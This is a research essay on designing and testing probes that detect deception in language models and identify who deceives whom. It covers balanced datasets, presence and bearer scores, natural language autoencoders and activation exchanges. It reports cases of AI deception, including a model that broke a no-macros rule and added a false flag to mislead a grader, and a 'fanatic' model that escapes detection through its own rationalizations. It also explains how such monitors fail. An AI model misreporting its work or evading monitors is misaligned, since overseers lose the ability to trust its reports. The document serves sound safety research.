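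3. **Turn.** Put half the texts in the user's message and half in the assistant's. Claude's emotion vectors were relative to the speaker, so a probe trained only on assistant turns might learn "the current speaker deceives".
4. **Target.** In the table, the assistant always deceives the user, so a probe could find the victim and infer the deceiver. Other texts should pair the assistant with the lawyer, the user with the banker, and so on. The captain and the cook should also trade places.

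One text has 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 versions, given four bearers, four clause orders, two voices, two turns and two targets. All 128 should go into the same set, either training or test, because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognizing a text it has seen.

The test set should also use new people and new sentence frames. A nurse and a pilot can replace the banker and the lawyer, and "the chatbot" and "the customer" can replace the assistant and the user. News reports, emails and relative clauses can replace the short statements. A classifier that counts runs of up to four words is a useful second baseline. It can classify the training texts correctly from the phrases "assistant deceived" or "deceived by the assistant", but it should do much worse on frames that put more words between the deceiver and the verb. A probe that does no better than this classifier may have learned the same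 shortcut.

Texts without deception use "thanked" in every clause. Because that one word distinguishes them from the other texts, the dataset also needs deceptions that can't be identified from a single verb, and texts that assert deception in one clause and deny it in another.

### Separate scores for presence and bearer

The presence score is the probe's AUROC for separating texts in which somebody deceives from texts in which nobody does. The bearer score is its accuracy at picking the right version from each pair, for example the one in which the assistant is the deceiver. The scores below are invented to illustrate a probe that does well on presence but no better than chance on the bearer.

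| Text | Assistant deceives | User deceives | Nobody deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

There are 8 × 4 = 32 comparisons between a version with deception and one without. The version with deception scores higher in 31 of them, so the presence AUROC is 0.97. The assistant's version scores higher than the user's for texts 1 and 3 and lower for texts 2 and 4, so the bearer accuracy is 50%.

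A combined score would hide this failure. Suppose the assistant deceives in every positive case, while nine in ten negative cases contain no deception and the rest contain deception by someone else. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.97 against the first group of negatives and 0.5 against the second, its overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.92. A developer who saw only that number might think the probe could identify the assistant as the deceiver.

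Small test sets can also mislead. With 200 independent pairs, a probe that guesses will score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. The 128 versions of one text are not independent, so the sample size is the number of different texts in the test.

Two controls help researchers interpret the bearer score. In the first, they randomly swap the bearer labels within training pairs, retrain the probe and test it on the true labels. Repeated runs should average about 50%, and a different average suggests a fault in the data or in how they split it. The second control is for a probe that reads only a few directions. Researchers compare it with a probe trained on the same number of random directions. Without this comparison, Dawlah and colleagues could have mistaken their J-space scores for weak evidence of binding.

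### Deception described and deception performed

The wording of the texts above determines their labels, so a researcher can make the user the deceiver by moving one verb. This doesn't work when the model is the deceiver, because a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker knows it is false and wants someone to believe it. The table shows how the same false sentence, "The inspection passed", could come from each bearer.

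| Bearer | Where the sentence appears | Evidence that the speaker knows it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Its own answer to the user | It gives the true result in a neutral setting |
| User | A message to the assistant | The user signed an attached report of the failure |
| Third party | An email the assistant reads | The sender signed the report |
| Fictional character | Dialogue in a story | The character watched the inspection fail in an earlier chapter |

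A researcher can write text showing that the concept applies to the user, a third party or a character, but evidence that it applies to the assistant has to come from the model's behaviour.

For one of their test sets, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that made it switch. They sampled each hinted question up to 16 times to get honest and deceptive answers to the same question. The ten matching answers show what the model believed before the hint, but the hint might also persuade it that its first answer was wrong. The method also doesn't show that the model intended to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov's experiment, which varied whether the manager already knew about the insider tip, comes closer to testing for intent.

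An easier method is to instruct the model to lie, but then the instruction predicts the label, as it did for the 2025 chat probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this problem in one of its datasets, which pairs 1,000 factual questions with system prompts asking for honest or false answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) therefore keeps a separate dataset of deception that the model was not told to commit, balanced by ratings of how deceptive each response is. This removes the instruction as a cue, but the ratings are judgements about the text and don't directly establish what the model believes.

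A probe that detects descriptions of deception may fail when the model itself deceives. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that lies with a "fanatic" model that produces rationalizations for its behaviour. A probe applied to each model's activations just before the final answer had the following detection rates.

| Text the model processed | Liar | Fanatic |
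|---|---|---|
| Its own generated reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Reasoning that someone else wrote | 100% | 100% |

The probe flagged the fanatic when the fanatic processed prewritten rationalizations but not when it generated its own, although the paper describes their meaning as the same. On prewritten text alone, the probe would have scored perfectly. The test had only seven scenarios, so the exact rates could change with more data. If the fanatic believes its rationalizations, it isn't lying, so a lie detector would be right not to flag it, and a developer would need another tool to find the harmful aim.

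### Datasets that vary self and other

Some recent datasets vary one part of the problem, such as who wrote a message or whose belief it contradicts.

To study authorship, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same 150 texts into an assistant, user or system message and compared the activations in 25 open models. The same approach would work for deception, because the deceiver in "I deceived you" depends on who says it. A classifier given only the message would identify the deceiver no better than chance, even if it took word order into account.

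In 13 of the 25 models, the activations for assistant messages clearly differed from those for both other kinds of message. Seven of these models also correctly identified their own messages when asked, some only after reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" as the author with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. The other 12 models showed neither result. In those models, the activations on a message's tokens may contain little that a probe could use to link the message to the assistant, so it would be better to take the speaker from the chat record.

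The texts did not have to come from the model being tested, so the result is about which turn a text appears in. It does not show whether the model believed the text or intended to mislead.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* varies who holds a belief. Its dataset has 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions truthfully as the ordinary assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the stricter test, the researchers put both answers under the character's system prompt, so the prompt did not indicate which was true. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried failed to separate the true answers from the false ones, particularly in this test.

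In another test, the system prompt gives a character a private false belief, such as Nora's belief that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it. A probe that follows the character's belief will treat 13 as the true answer. Of two similar tests, one made the false answer more likely than the true one, and the other made the false answer the only one that complied with a formatting instruction. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including some answers that conflicted with instructions.

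This supports the idea that better-balanced training data can remove a false cue without making the probe more complex. But the dataset labels any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief as a lie, even when the model is openly playing a character. A probe trained on these labels would identify whose belief a statement contradicts, but not who is trying to deceive whom.

Another option is to ask the model about its own state, but this needs a control question about another model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) steered models towards a concept and asked whether they detected an injected thought. It then showed the steered models a conversation with a different, fictional model and asked the same question about that model. In many layers, the steered models reported an injected thought in the fictional model about as often as in themselves, although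 they had no evidence about it. The steering may have made them more likely to report an injection without helping them tell which model it was in.

### Directions, entities and slots

A developer who has suitable data still has to choose what form the readout should take.

| Readout | What it returns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per bearer | A score for each bearer on a fixed list | It needs examples of every bearer, and "third party" covers many people |
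| Entity as a second input | A score for any entity that has a vector | The model may not mention the entity at any token |
| Slots | The concepts for the current and preceding characters | Someone must work out which character is current |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description in sentences | It can invent details |

A probe for "deceive" can have one direction, or set of weights, for each of four bearers and choose the bearer with the highest score. This design is probably the best one to start with, since most chats have only two parties. Another concept, such as harm, needs four more directions. A probe can also choose among names, as the subject and object probes of Zhang and McCoy do. In the language models they studied, an equation with roles for subject, verb and object explained over 60% of the variance in activations, so much of the information such a probe needs may already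 be present in a regular form.

If the people are not known in advance, the probe should take the entity as an input. One version is

*s*(*e*, *h*) = cos(*e*, *Uh*)

where *h* is the activation, *e* is the entity's vector and *U* is a trained matrix that extracts the deceiver's vector from *h*. The cosine is 1 when the extracted vector points the same way as *e*. The auditor with vector (3, 1) and the client with vector (2, 0) defeated a probe with fixed weights. If *U* extracts the agent correctly, "The auditor deceives the client" gives a score of 1 for the auditor and about 0.95 for the client. Reversing the sentence reverses the scores. The small margin comes from the similarity of the two vectors, and noise in a real activation could easily exceed it.

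The matrix also has many more weights than a linear probe. For activations with 5,120 entries, a full matrix has about 26 million weights. Writing it as the product of a 5,120 × 20 matrix and a 20 × 5,120 matrix reduces this to 204,800. Fitting that many weights still requires training on many different entities.

Slots are useful when a text introduces characters one after another. But the two-slot design is reliable only as far back as the preceding character, and Bogdan and Lindsey found no slot specific to the assistant. In a long transcript, an entity input would be easier to apply if the assistant has a usable vector. That vector could be an average over tokens that refer to the assistant, though nobody has shown that this works for deception.

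### Readouts in sentences

Unlike a list of words, a sentence can state who deceives whom. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic that turns an activation into such a description. It uses two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average of

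‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and AR is the reconstructor. Both models start as copies of the model under study and first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. After further training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Some of the autoencoder's descriptions include relations that the J-lens leaves out. When Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, one description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which identifies the model as the target of the manipulation. When Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros, it added a flag claiming that it had used none. The descriptions presented the flag as a way to mislead a grader, which identifies the grader as the target and implies that the model is the deceiver.

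But the training never checks whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the input. General themes were right more often than specific details, which matters for binding because "the text concerns deception" is a theme and "the user is the deceiver" is a detail. Claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers measured accuracy only for claims about the input, since nobody could check claims about the model's thinking in the same way.

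Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased. Both may be right, since they used different models and measures. The second paper proposes modelling the whole range of activations that a description could fit, which slowed this increase in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

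A verbalizer may also mostly reconstruct the nearby text and guess the rest. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on models trained to conceal a secret word such as "moon" or "ship". The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizers were trained on the original models, so they had not learned the secrets beforehand. This is good evidence that they read something from the activations, but it concerns the presence of one word, not a role.

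Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description is correct about what the activation represents. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on one released autoencoder by passing competing descriptions through the reconstructor and checking which result was closer to the real activation.

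| Competing description | Original description scored higher |
|---|---|
| Description of a different conversation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
| Same description with one claim changed | 60.2%, with a standard error of 6.7 points |

The 60.2% result is only about one and a half standard errors (6.7 points each) above chance. The test favoured the tool in one respect, because the reconstructor had access to the real activation and a human reader would not. Rewording a description without changing its meaning had little effect, so the two models probably had not developed a private code.

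The test assumes that the autoencoder's original description is true, but such descriptions often contain false claims. If the changed claim was already false, both descriptions are wrong and the comparison has no correct answer. Besides using the reconstructor's preference, a reviewer can judge a description by checking many of its claims against the transcript.

None of the published tests swaps the roles in a description. Denamganaï labelled the altered claims false because they contained something absent from the conversation. That rule can't label "the user deceived the assistant", because all of those words occur in the conversation even when the assistant was the deceiver. The balanced texts could supply the missing labels. A researcher would collect descriptions for both versions of a pair, ask a judge who can't see the texts to identify the deceiver in each description, and report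 the judge's accuracy and the share of descriptions that name nobody. The researcher could also use the reconstructor to compare each correct description with its role-swapped counterpart, which might be an especially hard test because the two would contain the same words.

The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A developer could use a probe, which takes little compute, to choose positions, run the autoencoder there to suggest who the concept applies to, and then check that suggestion by other means.

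### Exchanging the bearer

If a probe has high accuracy on new people and frames, the activations contain information about who the concept applies to. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can swap that person for another in the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

Suppose a text says either that the user deceived the banker or that the banker deceived the user. The model has time to verify only one person's statements and must choose whose. The model is never asked who deceived whom, but the sensible choice depends on it. The researchers take an activation from a donor text and copy its values along the probe's directions into the model's run on a recipient text.

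*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) concerns confidence, but its design is suitable for the controls. Its donors and recipients each have either high or low confidence, giving four combinations. The researchers use the same recipients with both kinds of donor, and match donors to recipients in length. For deception, the combinations would be as follows. The rates at which the model checks the banker are invented.

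| Recipient text | Donor: user deceives | Donor: banker deceives |
|---|---|---|
| User deceives | 18% | 63% |
| Banker deceives | 35% | 84% |

Without any edit, the rates might be 10% in the first row and 92% in the second. Copying an activation from a donor with the same deceiver moves them to 18% and 84%, which shows the general disturbance from inserting a foreign activation. Changing the donor's deceiver moves them by a further 45 and 49 points, and only this further change is evidence about the bearer.

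Li and colleagues carried out a comparable exchange for authorship. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which an assistant message differed most from the same text as a user message. They then gave assistant messages the values that user messages had along those directions, and vice versa. They tested six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. In all seven cases, giving an assistant message the user-message values reduced the rate at which the model claimed to have written it to 7% or less. The reverse edit made models claim to have written user messages, though the size of the effect varied widely.

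The edits also affected how the models played a game in which they had to act differently depending on who had announced a secret number, though they were never asked about authorship. For the models that could play the game, at least one of the edits changed their role as predicted under every set of rules, while random directions changed it by at most two percentage points. The models still answered at least 93% of unrelated questions correctly, so they probably used the directions to keep track of whose message it was.

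If a similar exchange for deception had no effect, the edit might be too weak. Dawlah and colleagues suggest copying the complete activation from the sentence with the opposite roles as a check on their own experiment, and the same check would help here. If copying the complete activation changes the model's choice but exchanging the probe's directions does not, the probe is probably reading information that the model doesn't use for this task. If neither changes it, the researchers may have edited the wrong layer or token.

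Researchers could also make the exchange without a donor. Zhang and McCoy found that in ModernBERT, an embedding model, replacing a sentence's subject shifted the sentence's vector in nearly the same direction whatever the rest of the sentence said, and their equation predicted that direction well. With an autoencoder, a researcher could edit "the user deceived the banker" to "the banker deceived the user", reconstruct both versions and steer the model with the difference between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with "reward" and "penalty" in a toy setting, and the model changed its answers accordingly, but nobody has reported doing it with roles.

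For deception by the model, the exchange could start with the model's own false answer. Replacing the answer's values along the authorship directions with the user's should move a bearer probe's reading from the assistant to the user and leave the presence reading high. The model should also become more likely to challenge the answer, as it might if the user had made the false claim. But this would change only the speaker. The model's aim in giving the answer might be represented elsewhere, and testing that would require varying what the model had to gain and what its listener already knew.
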